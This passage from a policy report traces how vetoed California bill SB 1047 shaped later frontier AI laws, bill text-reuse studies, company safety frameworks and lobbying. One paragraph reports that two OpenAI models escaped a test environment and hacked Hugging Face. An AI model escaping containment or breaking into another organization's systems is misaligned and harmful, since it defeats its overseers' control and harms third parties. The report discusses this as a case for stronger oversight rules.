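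LegiList records HB 797 as enacted in April 2026. If the final Virginia law still does what the summary describes, McNerney's office was wrong to call SB 813 the first of its kind. The idea behind both bills dates to at least 2019, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators for AI.

The IVO's role changed between the 2025 plan and the June draft. Under the 2025 plan, a developer could have chosen to hire a private certifier in return for legal protection. Under the June draft, a large developer would have to hire an IVO and give it access to unredacted records and staff, and could face enforcement action over the IVO's findings. The FRONTIER Act kept the outside verifiers. If the federal drafters did take the idea from Fathom's plan, they changed it from a benefit for developers into a duty.

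### Reasonable care and the duty of care

Section 1714 of California's Civil Code already makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property or person. Someone suing an AI developer for negligence would generally have to prove that the developer owed them a duty, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused the injury.

SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would have added little to what a careless developer already owed someone it had injured. It would mainly have let the state act before anyone was hurt. Suppose a developer plans to release a model with poor safeguards against weapons research. Nobody has been injured yet, so nobody can sue for damages. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable, and could have sought a fine if the threat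 was imminent.

The bill would also have directed courts judging a developer's care to consider the quality of its safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. The comparison could have encouraged companies to improve on one another's practices, though it might also have protected a company whose competitors were equally careless. The bill would also have voided contracts meant to waive or shift liability under it.

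SB 53 contains no duty of reasonable care. An Illinois bill's statement of purpose includes the line "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", probably copied from SB 53's findings, but the line gives the state no new way to enforce that care. Ordinary negligence law still applies in California, and an injured person might use a company's published framework as evidence of which risks the company knew about.

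The Senate negotiations of September 2026 revived the idea of a duty of care at the federal level. The proposed duty resembles SB 1047's because both would require developers to try to prevent catastrophic harm, not only describe how they manage it. None of the accounts of the talks or of SB 1047 cited here connects the two. Tort law and a children's online safety bill with a duty of care for platforms are obvious common sources. The Senate passed that bill in July 2024, but the House never voted on it.

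The two duties could also have opposite effects on liability. SB 1047's duties were expressly additional to those in other laws. The Senate proposal would override state AI laws, but its text has not been published, so we can't tell whether it would also displace ordinary negligence claims. If it did, a federal duty of care might leave some injured people with weaker claims than they have now, even though it sounds stricter than SB 53.

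### Which duties survive

The duties that became law, such as writing and following a framework, mostly let developers set their own safety standards. The provisions that California dropped would have given outsiders more power, by having courts judge reasonable care, auditors check it, or officials change the rules. The Illinois audit still largely leaves the standard to developers, because the auditor checks the company against a framework that the company wrote. The federal proposals to judge whether a framework is adequate would leave less to developers, but Congress has not enacted them.

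Other provisions fit less well. California dropped customer checks, even though they consisted largely of record-keeping. The checks would have applied to cloud companies as well as AI developers, which may have led businesses with little else at stake to oppose them. Whistleblower protection restricts what a developer can do to its own staff, but it survived in a weaker form, perhaps because it extended a familiar part of employment law. Illinois dropped ILCompute, a public computing cluster, even though it would have imposed nothing on developers and cost nothing until the state funded it.

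New York is a more serious exception because its Department of Financial Services could eventually add requirements that are not in the act. New York and Illinois also set stricter deadlines for reporting incidents than California does, so one legislature can strengthen a duty that another weakened.

Some provisions that favored developers have also failed. California's SB 813 would have given them a liability shield, but it did not pass, and the state's main business lobby was among its opponents. In Illinois, Cunningham's bill to limit developers' liability did not become law, but SB 315 did.

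New York and Illinois copied most of their text from California's SB 53, so the three state laws are not independent evidence of which duties survive. Much of the pattern reflects one set of negotiations in Sacramento in the summer of 2025. Illinois legislators made a separate choice to add audits, which California had chosen not to require.

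## What large samples of bills show

A close reading of SB 1047 and its successors can show that drafters copied from a failed bill, but not how common copying is. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, too many to compare by hand. Political scientists have therefore adapted methods from plagiarism detection and genetics to compare bills by computer.

### How researchers measure copied text

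Researchers who study text reuse split each bill into sections, sentences or word sequences and use a computer to score how similar each pair of passages is. They ignore pairs that score below a chosen cut-off, and remove or discount boilerplate, the stock phrases that appear in laws on any subject.

The simplest scores count shared words and ignore their order, which is a serious weakness with legislation. "The developer shall notify the agency" and "The agency shall notify the developer" contain the same words, so these scores would rate them as identical, although they put the duty on opposite parties.

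Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, used the Smith-Waterman algorithm from molecular biology, which lines up two texts in order and finds the highest-scoring stretch. They gave 3 points for each matching word and deducted 2 for a mismatch and 3 for a gap, where one text has a word that the other lacks. When several gaps came in a row, they deducted less for the later ones.

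Suppose that a failed bill and a later law contain these invented clauses:

- Failed bill: "A large developer shall publish a safety protocol within 30 days."
- Later law: "Each frontier developer shall publish a written safety framework within 30 days."

The best match starts at "developer", because the words before it differ and would only lose points.

| Failed bill | Later law | Points | Running total |
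|---|---|---|---|
| developer shall publish a | developer shall publish a | +12 | 12 |
| (gap) | written | −3 | 9 |
| safety | safety | +3 | 12 |
| protocol | framework | −2 | 10 |
| within 30 days | within 30 days | +9 | 19 |

The pair scores 19. If the law had copied all 11 words of the failed bill's clause, the pair would have scored 33. Scores therefore depend heavily on the length of the matching text, and a score of 100 requires at least 34 matching words.

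The scores depend much less on meaning. Replacing "shall" with "may" in the later law would turn the duty into an option, but the score would only fall from 19 to 14. The change from "and" to "or" that widened the definition of a frontier model in Illinois's SB 3444 would also hardly affect a score.

To discount boilerplate, Linder and colleagues compared the vocabulary of each matched passage with that of 1,000 randomly chosen matches, and reduced the passage's score in proportion to the average similarity. On a scale from 0 to 1, an average similarity of 0.2 would reduce a score of 19 to 15.2, while a stock phrase with an average similarity of 0.7 would drop from 19 to 5.7. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, instead trained a program on passages that people had labeled, and discarded whatever it classified as boilerplate. Both methods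 could miss the standard one-sentence definition of AI, because it is common in AI bills but rare in legislation generally.

A low cut-off lets in false matches, while a high one misses passages that drafters have reworded. Wilkerson and colleagues chose theirs by checking scores against 3,400 matches they had judged by hand. In those tests, they caught 97% of the policy ideas that two bills shared, but about a third of the matches they flagged were false, mostly because of boilerplate the program had missed. They then labeled more boilerplate to reduce these errors.

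### Testing the method on 500,000 bills

Linder and colleagues tested their measure on about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015, including many that never became law. They could not compare every pair, so they used a search engine to pick the 500 most similar bills for each bill. This gave them about 225 million scored pairs, with a median score of 18. Only 1.3 million pairs, or 0.6%, scored above 100.

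They then checked whether high scores occurred where other evidence pointed to related policies.

- The National Conference of State Legislatures publishes tables of bills on the same subject. Linder and colleagues took 1,000 bills from 34 of these tables and paired bills from different states. Only 6% of the pairs came from the same table, but most pairs with scores well above 100 did. Many other pairs from the same table had low scores.
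- Earlier research had identified pairs of states in which one often adopted the other's policies. The total score between such states was about 46% higher than between other states.
- Most pairs of bills were hardly more alike when their sponsors had similar ideologies. The highest scores, however, came disproportionately from like-minded sponsors.

A high score is therefore good evidence that two bills share content, but a low score is poor evidence that they don't. On a measure that combines false and missed matches, where 1 is perfect, the algorithm reached 0.17, compared with 0.15 for a simple word comparison and 0.06 for guessing. Taking word order into account improved the results modestly.

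Linder and colleagues also found more shared text among Republican bills than among Democratic ones. About 0.66% of pairs of Republican bills from different states scored above 100, compared with 0.43% of Democratic pairs. Democrats were the lead sponsors of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, so the higher rate of shared text among Republicans does not explain why those laws are so alike.

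Linder and colleagues left out pairs of bills from the same state because their tests concerned similarities between states. Their results therefore can't show how often a bill like SB 1047 is followed in the same legislature by a reworked version like SB 53.

### Failed bills inside successful ones

The best large-scale evidence that text from failed bills becomes law comes from Congress. Wilkerson and colleagues traced the origins of the Affordable Care Act, the 906-page health care law of 2010. The law began as a short bill about mortgages for military personnel, and the Senate replaced the entire text. The bill's own history is therefore almost useless for finding where the health care provisions came from.

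Wilkerson and colleagues compared the law with the other bills of the same Congress. Of the law's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 earlier bills, and only four of those bills became law on their own. Some of the others were committee drafts of the same reform, so it is too harsh to say they failed. But 124 sections of the law matched bills published before the first of those drafts.

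About a quarter of the matching bills had Republican sponsors, although no Republican voted for the law. In at least one case, a sponsor's own account supports the textual evidence. Representative Carolyn Maloney, a Democrat, wrote on her website that a provision of her bill on breastfeeding at work had become part of the law.

Such clear cases are unusual. Wilkerson and colleagues warn that most laws exist as published bills for months or years before they pass, so a bill that shares text with a law may have copied it from the law's earlier versions. The mortgage bill avoided this problem because it contained no health care text for anyone to copy. In a 2025 article on seven landmark laws, an article listed by the Center for Effective Lawmaking, Jeremy Gelman calls the origins of policy ideas in Congress "sometimes untraceable".

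In *More Effective Than We Thought*, Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson (2019) looked for "hitchhikers", whole bills that had become law inside other bills. They searched two decades of legislation and report in LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* that hitchhikers made up about half of all the bills that became law. Members introduce about 10,000 bills in a typical Congress, and about 300 become law. If those 300 are all stand-alone laws, counting hitchhikers roughly doubles the share of bills that become law, from 3% to 6%.

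Counting hitchhikers, the bills that become law inside other bills, also doubles the number of members with at least one success. Many of the added members are in the minority party or hold no leadership post. More Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own. *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, by Volden, Wiseman and colleagues, covers 30 years of legislation and finds that hitchhikers now outnumber stand-alone laws. It also finds that members who are good at passing their own bills are generally good at getting them into other people's. Hitchhiking may therefore help less powerful members less than the number of new successes suggests.

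The official record of a frontier AI bill can be misleading. Supporters of preemption have already tried to attach it to a budget bill and a defense bill. If Congress put the text of the FRONTIER Act into a future defense bill, the act's own record would still show that it had died in committee.

But a hitchhiker usually fails only as a separate bill. Its content becomes law within the same two-year Congress, often with its sponsor's help. Casas Salleras and colleagues had not yet studied bills whose text became law in a later Congress, or only in part. SB 53 took up parts of SB 1047 in a later session, so their figures are little help in estimating how often this happens.

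Whether a partly enacted bill counts as having become law also depends on how much of it must survive. The legislative tracker GovTrack, which covers only Congress, links a bill to later laws when they incorporate at least about a third of its provisions, according to FreeGovInfo's *How a complex network of bills becomes a law*. Under a similar rule, SB 1047 would count only if weakened provisions were included. California kept two of the bill's nine main provisions, or 22%, and including the two that legislators weakened raises the figure to 44%.

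### How much AI bills copy

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), examined 1,804 AI bills introduced in state legislatures and Congress between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. It compared them with three model bills: one reportedly from the human resources software company Workday, one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and one from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group.

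Pham and colleagues split every text into sentences and ignored any shorter than ten words. They scored each pair of sentences by how many insertions and deletions would turn one into the other. A bill counted as "highly similar" to a model text if at least ten of the model's sentences had a match of 80% or more in the bill.

| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 |
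| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 |

At most 25 of the 1,804 bills, or 1.4%, passed this test. News coverage and opposition in 2024 may partly explain the fall in matches with Workday's model, as Pham and colleagues suggest, though the 2025 data cover less than four months.

A match also does not show who copied whom. The Lawyers' Committee released its model bill in December 2023, yet four of the matching bills date from that year. Unless legislators introduced or rewrote those bills after the release, the committee must have borrowed from them, or both must have used an older text.

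The cut-off also affected the results. An earlier investigation by the news site The Record had linked six state bills to Workday's model. Pham and colleagues largely confirmed its findings, but a Connecticut bill on the list fell below their cut-off. They also found an Oklahoma bill that The Record had not listed.

Their method would miss much of the link between SB 1047 and SB 53. They used only the most recent version of each bill, and SB 53 lost its mandatory audits and the term "safety and security protocol" shortly before it passed. They also cut bills longer than 5,000 words down to the passages around their search terms, which could remove distinctive clauses.

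Kim's 2025 dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, compares the full texts of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025 with one another rather than with model bills. Kim found four patterns of similarity. Legislators reintroduced bills in their own state in later sessions, and they introduced duplicate texts within one session. Bills from different states often used similar language, but only a few reused text from another state's earlier session. Kim concluded that similarity often reflects legislative routine and signaling rather than the direct spread of policy between states. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a 2026 conference summary of a similar analysis, also describes copying between states as rare and mostly confined to definitions.

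These findings are consistent with the convergence of frontier bills. MultiState counted only a dozen safety bills like SB 53 among the 1,102 AI bills of 2025. Even if all twelve had been identical copies, they would have made up only 66 of the more than 600,000 possible pairs, or about one in 9,200, which is too few to visibly change the average similarity.

Kim also finished in August 2025, before Hochul and New York's legislature adopted California's text and before Illinois copied it. Frontier developers offer the same models in every state, so they and legislators have a reason to want matching rules. A bill on AI in schools has to fit each state's education law, so its drafters gain less from another state's wording.

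Kim found that legislators often reintroduce failed bills in the same state but rarely reuse text from another state's earlier session. Wiener's second attempt after SB 1047 was therefore fairly ordinary, while New York's use of the bill's vocabulary was unusual. This makes New York the more interesting case for studying whether failed bills influence people other than their sponsors.

### What predicts introduction and passage

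*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing the effect of earlier bills. It covers 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. It estimates how a state's chances of adopting an AI law in a given year depended on various conditions, including how many AI bills its legislators had already introduced.

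Parinandi and colleagues found that each earlier bill in a state roughly doubled the odds that the state would adopt its first AI law. This result is relevant to failed bills because the analysis dropped states once they adopted a law, so none of the earlier bills had become law. However, when the researchers kept states in the data after their first law, the effect almost disappeared and was no longer statistically significant. Each earlier bill also raised the odds of a new AI bill being introduced by about 22%.

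Even the stronger result does not show that the earlier bills helped. A state whose legislators care about AI will probably introduce more bills and pass more laws, whether or not one bill influences the next. Kim's findings suggest that some of the "earlier bills" were versions of the same bill. The estimate is also fragile because there are no more than 27 laws from which to separate the effects of 15 conditions.

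Parinandi and colleagues found no significant effect from a neighboring state adopting an AI law, which agrees with Kim's finding of little copying between states. They found less AI legislation when unemployment or inflation was high. Inflation was a single national figure for each year, though, so the inflation result depends on comparing only a few years.

Two Brookings Institution studies use qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that tend to occur with an outcome. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, examined where legislators introduced 385 bills in 2025. Younger, wealthier and more Democratic states were the most active. Denford and colleagues concluded that some states hold back because they lack the money and staff to write such laws, and others because they oppose regulation.

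In *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (2026), the same researchers looked at which bills had passed by October 2025. Bills on governance, such as those setting up new institutions, had the highest passage rate, with 44 of 114 becoming law. Among bills on transparency and trust, 15.5% had passed and 80% were still active. Fewer than 5% of these had failed outright, so the study offers little evidence about what happens after a bill fails.

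The table compares these results with Kim's statistical analysis of passage.

| Condition | Parinandi and colleagues | Kim | Denford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Larger economies more likely to adopt a law; income per person has no clear effect | Larger economies less likely to pass a given bill | Richer states introduce more bills and have more failures |
| Education | No clear effect | Higher education goes with less success | More failures in highly educated states, but low skills also go with not passing bills |
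| Party | Some evidence that full Democratic control helps | Helps if the sponsor is aligned with the legislature and governor | Bills less likely to fail outright under Democratic governors |
| Technology and business | Not included | More technology jobs go with more success | A weak business environment goes with not passing bills |

The results on wealth seem to conflict mainly because the researchers asked different questions. California can be more likely than a small state to pass at least one AI law even if each of its many bills is less likely to pass. A failed bill in California is therefore weaker evidence of general opposition than a failed bill in a state that introduces only one or two.

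The results on party may not last. Parinandi and colleagues found that votes on AI bills became more partisan between 2019 and 2022. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) uses four case studies and a survey of 129 legislators in 44 states to examine how an apparently bipartisan subject can become partisan. Frontier AI has not followed a simple party pattern so far, as the votes on SB 1047 and SB 315 showed.

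An "AI law" may not regulate anything. In *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, Langehennig and Roney (2026) searched about 1.45 million state bills, found 3,124 on AI, and classified each one using a language model with human checks. Of these, 61.7% were regulatory, and about a quarter only set up task forces, studies or reports. A condition that helps a state create a task force may not help it pass a bill that would expose OpenAI to fines. Studies of passage that mix the two kinds of bill are therefore a poor guide to whether frontier bills will pass.

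### An experiment on state legislators

None of these studies can easily separate a bill's effect from the interests of the people who introduced it, but an experiment can, because researchers randomly assign who receives which information. Schiff and Schiff ran one with an AI think tank in late 2021 and described it in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). They emailed an invitation to a webinar on AI to all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States.

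Each legislator received one of six messages. Some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or growing competition with China. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. The control message only described the think tank. Schiff and Schiff recorded whether legislators clicked on the material, registered for the webinar or attended it. They had registered their plan in advance, according to the abstract of the journal article *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*.

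Legislators who received a story were 30% more likely to engage than those who received the control message, and expert information worked about equally well. Framing the message around economic competition or ethical harm made no clear difference. It did in Schiff's study of social media and Congress, but that study concerned public debate, not direct messages to legislators.

In the experiment, legislators in states that had not yet passed an AI law were significantly more likely to engage. If the same is true of frontier AI, a well-publicized failure in California could attract attention in states without their own law. SB 1047 offered a dramatic story about a veto and a detailed text with expert analysis, the two kinds of material that increased engagement.

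However, the experiment measured only early interest. Schiff and Schiff did not measure how legislators voted or what they introduced, and a 30% increase in clicks may produce no increase in bills. They also ran the experiment a year before the release of ChatGPT, when a first email about AI was more of a novelty than it is now.

### The study that nobody has done

No study has tested whether a failed frontier AI bill makes a later law more likely or changes what that law contains. These two questions need separate tests.

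For the likelihood of a law, a researcher could estimate an equation of this kind for each state and year:

log odds of a new law = a + b × (earlier failed bill) + c × (law in another state) + d × (interest in AI)

Here *b* is the effect of the failed bill. If *b* were 0.69, the failed bill would double the odds of a state passing a law, raising a 5% chance to about 9.5%. The other terms allow for the possibility that legislators were copying an enacted law or already wanted to act. Researchers could measure that interest using news coverage and legislators' speeches from before the failed bill.

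Only California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, which is too few to provide enough data. The study would also have to include subjects on which many bills have passed and many have failed, such as deepfakes, data privacy and chatbots. That would show whether failed technology bills generally influence later laws, but frontier AI bills might still be exceptions.

The equation also would not solve the main problem, which is that bills do not fail at random. A bill that nearly passes probably had more support to begin with. A researcher could avoid this bias by using the House of Lords ballot, which randomly decides which peers' bills have the best chance of a debate. With the full list of entries, the researcher could compare bills near the top of the draw with those near the bottom, and see whether ministers later adopted more from the top group. Since almost all of these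 bills fail, the comparison would show how a debate affects later adoption of a failed bill. It would have to cover all subjects over many years, because few bills in the ballot concern AI.

To test whether a failed bill shaped the content of a later law, the researcher would need every version of both, as well as older texts that both drafters could have used. Suppose that 18 of the law's 40 clauses match the failed bill, and 11 of those also match an older executive order, model bill or published company policy. The failed bill is then the earliest known source for the other seven. The researcher would then repeat the comparison with other failed bills on the subject. If an obscure bill also has about seven such matches, the matches probably reflect common drafting habits.

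A sponsor may keep introducing similar bills after one fails, so researchers should look separately at laws sponsored by other legislators, especially laws passed after the original sponsor left office.

An experiment could directly test whether failed bills shape later AI governance by changing legislators' views. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) used field experiments to measure how staff briefings and other information affect legislators' positions. Researchers could similarly offer a briefing on SB 53 to legislators in states without a frontier law, and add an account of SB 1047 and its veto for a random half of them. If that half showed more interest in audits or shutdown duties, learning about the failed bill would have changed what they were willing to consider. Researchers would have to measure interest by counting requests for draft text or asking legislators which provisions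 they would support, because a dozen frontier bills a year among 7,300 legislators is too few to reveal a difference in bills introduced.

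## What company documents and lobbying show

Leading AI companies had written safety plans before any legislature required one. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, the month Wiener released SB 294 and five months before SB 1047. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to METR's own work that year. Company policies and the bills are therefore similar partly because legislators copied companies.

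### What companies were already doing

Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee in July 2024 that SB 1047's safety and security protocols were "broadly similar in spirit" to its own policy and to those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a smaller developer. Under such a policy, a company tests each new generation of models for the ability to cause a catastrophe and adds safeguards when a model passes a set level of risk. In May 2024, while SB 1047 was before the legislature, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish plans of this kind. Senator Scott Wiener's office said in a press release that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments".

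SB 1047 would have added a legal duty to have a safety plan and to be honest about it. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom in August that some companies still had no plan, others were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. Companies had not volunteered for audits under state rules, checks on cloud customers, a new state agency or a duty of care that the attorney general could enforce. SB 53 left all of these out, so California mostly enacted what leading companies already said they did.

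### Policies published after the veto

METR (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies by March 2025. The Seoul promise explains this growth better than SB 1047, because the companies had agreed to publish before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The twelve included Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada, which had less reason than a San Francisco company to plan around a vetoed California bill.

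Most of these policies don't use the bills' harm thresholds. Anthropic's 2023 policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as its example of a catastrophe, and OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework of April 2025 used the same scale. Google DeepMind and Meta mainly describe dangerous abilities and outcomes in words. The bills' figures are far lower than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so the companies and legislators don't seem to have taken their numbers from each other.

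The match is closer on audits. In October 2024, Anthropic revised its policy and promised to hire an outside party about once a year to check whether it had followed its own procedures. SB 1047 would have required a broader audit every year. But Anthropic published the revision only 16 days after the veto, so it must have done much of the work while the bill was still pending. It may have been preparing for the bill to become law, or it may have thought that outside checks were a good idea, as it had told Newsom in August.

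xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used figures closer to the bills' than any other company did. Its draft framework of February 2025 concentrated on requests that might help someone kill more than 100 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, whether by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or with a weapon of mass destruction (xAI, 2025). SB 1047 used neither figure. The RAISE Act used both, although it counted serious injuries along with deaths. New York's legislature did not pass the act until June 2025, so xAI cannot have copied the text that passed. Bores may already have been circulating a draft that xAI drew on, or New York's drafters may have borrowed from xAI.

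SB 1047 and xAI's draft may also have had advisers in common. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also advises xAI. The center's political arm cosponsored SB 1047, and xAI's draft relies on several tests and papers that the center helped produce. Musk had also publicly supported the bill. These people could easily have shared a figure with each other without anyone copying it from the bill.

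The February draft also said xAI would "immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat and would fully shut down a system if leaving it running made a catastrophe materially more likely. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown. In August 2025, xAI (2025) changed "would" to "may" in both promises but kept the figures of 100 deaths and $1 billion.

### Documents written to comply with SB 53

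SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic published its compliance plan on 19 December 2025, becoming the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Such documents are evidence of what a statute can make companies write, but not that a failed bill persuaded anyone.

At the end of December, xAI (2025) renamed its document a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", stated that it complied with SB 53, dropped the 100-death figure and quoted the law's full definition of catastrophic risk. That definition includes the words "oversight, intervention, or supervision" from SB 1047, the vetoed bill. The words appear in xAI's policy only because SB 53 includes them.

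SB 53 changed xAI's wording more than its standards. Both the August and December versions allow xAI to release a model that lies in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. The law sets no minimum safety standard, so xAI had no legal reason to lower that limit. By June 2026, xAI was taking its risk categories from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (xAI, 2026).

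A framework that the law requires can still create legal risk for a company. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without following its own safety commitments. SB 53 makes this an alleged violation of state law, where previously it would have been only a complaint about a broken promise. The report describes the group's claim but no finding by the attorney general.

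### What Anthropic asked for and got

In a July 2024 letter to the committee, copied to Wiener, Anthropic listed the changes that would win its support for SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* reports that legislators amended the bill in August in response to several parties, including Anthropic. Anthropic judged the amended bill to be about halfway between the original and its own version. The table follows some of Anthropic's requests through to SB 53.

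| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but a board and an existing agency took some of its powers | No new regulator |
| Before any harm, enforce only against missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent dangers | Fines only for harm or an imminent threat, but wide power to seek court orders | Fines for missing documents, false statements and ignored plans |
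| Treat the quality of a company's plan as evidence of reasonable care | Granted | No such rule |
| Cover fine-tuned models only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million | No separate rule |
| Drop checks on cloud customers | Refused | Dropped |
| Drop the catch-all category of harm | Refused | Dropped |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Refused | Granted |
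| Allow 15 days, not 72 hours, to report an incident | Refused | Granted |

In 2024, legislators refused the requests in the last four rows, but all four are in the law that Newsom signed a year later. The 15-day deadline is the most specific match. Wiener's drafters had Anthropic's letter, so they could have taken the figure from there, though nothing in the public record shows that they did. If they did, SB 53 drew on the objections to SB 1047 as well as parts of its text. That would fit the bargaining model, except that a sponsor can learn more from a company's letter than from a veto message, because the company lists the changes that would win its support.

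SB 53 omits the request that Anthropic considered most important, which was that developers share liability for a catastrophe if their poor safety plans contributed to it. The company had argued that courts would rightly not blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's plans, but that AI developers are different because they can train a model to refuse. In August 2024, Anthropic warned Newsom that disclosure alone would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. It suggested stronger liability, insurance rules or private regulators, the last of which was the idea behind the original SB 813.

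Thirteen months later, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. It said it had considered the lessons of SB 1047 and preferred the new bill to the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because precise testing rules would soon be out of date. Anthropic also argued for writing existing practice into law because competition could otherwise push companies to cut back their safety programs. xAI's change from "would" to "may" a few weeks earlier is an example of this.

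### OpenAI's change of position

Other companies left less room to negotiate. Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with concerns about SB 1047, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told him that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill because it thought Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier models, so no amendment could have met its objection without removing the bill's substance. Wiener replied that the company's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

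The same letter supported three bills in Congress: one to write the federal AI testing body into law, one to give researchers shared computing power, and one on AI education. The first two proposals reappeared in the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act. None of the three bills would have regulated developers much, so they were easy for a developer to support.

OpenAI's next request, made a month before SB 53 passed, was more practical. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just promised to sign the code and already had a federal agreement, so California's law would have required almost nothing new of it. SB 53 contains no such general exemption. Illinois's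 SB 3444, the failed bill to limit developers' liability, later offered protection to companies that committed to the EU's rules. The idea is the same, but that doesn't show that it came from OpenAI.

OpenAI has since endorsed several state laws. The timing matters, because support after a law is settled costs a company little.

- SB 53: OpenAI did not support the bill until Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.
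- The RAISE Act: IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support when Hochul signed it. By then she had already secured the rewrite.
- SB 315: An OpenAI representative told an Illinois Senate committee in April 2026, before the bill passed, that aligned state laws could create "a de facto national direction of travel", as reported by Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.
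- SB 813: Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, endorsed it in September, after the legislature had passed it.

Illinois is therefore the best evidence of a real change. OpenAI backed a bill requiring yearly audits while legislators could still have removed that requirement and other parts of the industry were attacking it. TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress were also opposed.

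In August 2026, OpenAI went further and asked California to strengthen SB 53. The previous month, two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the law had not required OpenAI to report it. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to bypass another organization's security and obtain confidential information. SB 1047, which OpenAI had opposed, defined incidents more broadly and might well have covered the escape. OpenAI attributes its reversals to a recent jump in what its models can do, so we can't conclude from them that SB 1047 changed the company's mind.

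Companies may also have less flattering reasons to support regulation. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, 2026) that costly monitoring rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he added that the rules might be necessary anyway. Supporting tougher rules also helps a company's reputation after a public failure. A company can have all of these motives at once, and a public endorsement doesn't show which ones it has.

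OpenAI has been less specific about federal legislation. In the September essay, Lehane called for mandatory national rules and said the company expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but he named no bill. The essay describes a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible laws and Congress later makes them national. If that happens, a federal law would carry over provisions of SB 53, including some that came from SB 1047.

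### Campaign money

In August 2025, opponents of state regulation launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates). *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network started with about $100 million and supports light regulation under national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm had fought SB 1047, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors.

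Public First, a rival network that favors stronger safeguards, followed a few months later. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections.

Leading the Future's first named target was Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who cosponsored the RAISE Act, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns against large technology companies. Bores was running for Congress in New York's 12th District. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries.

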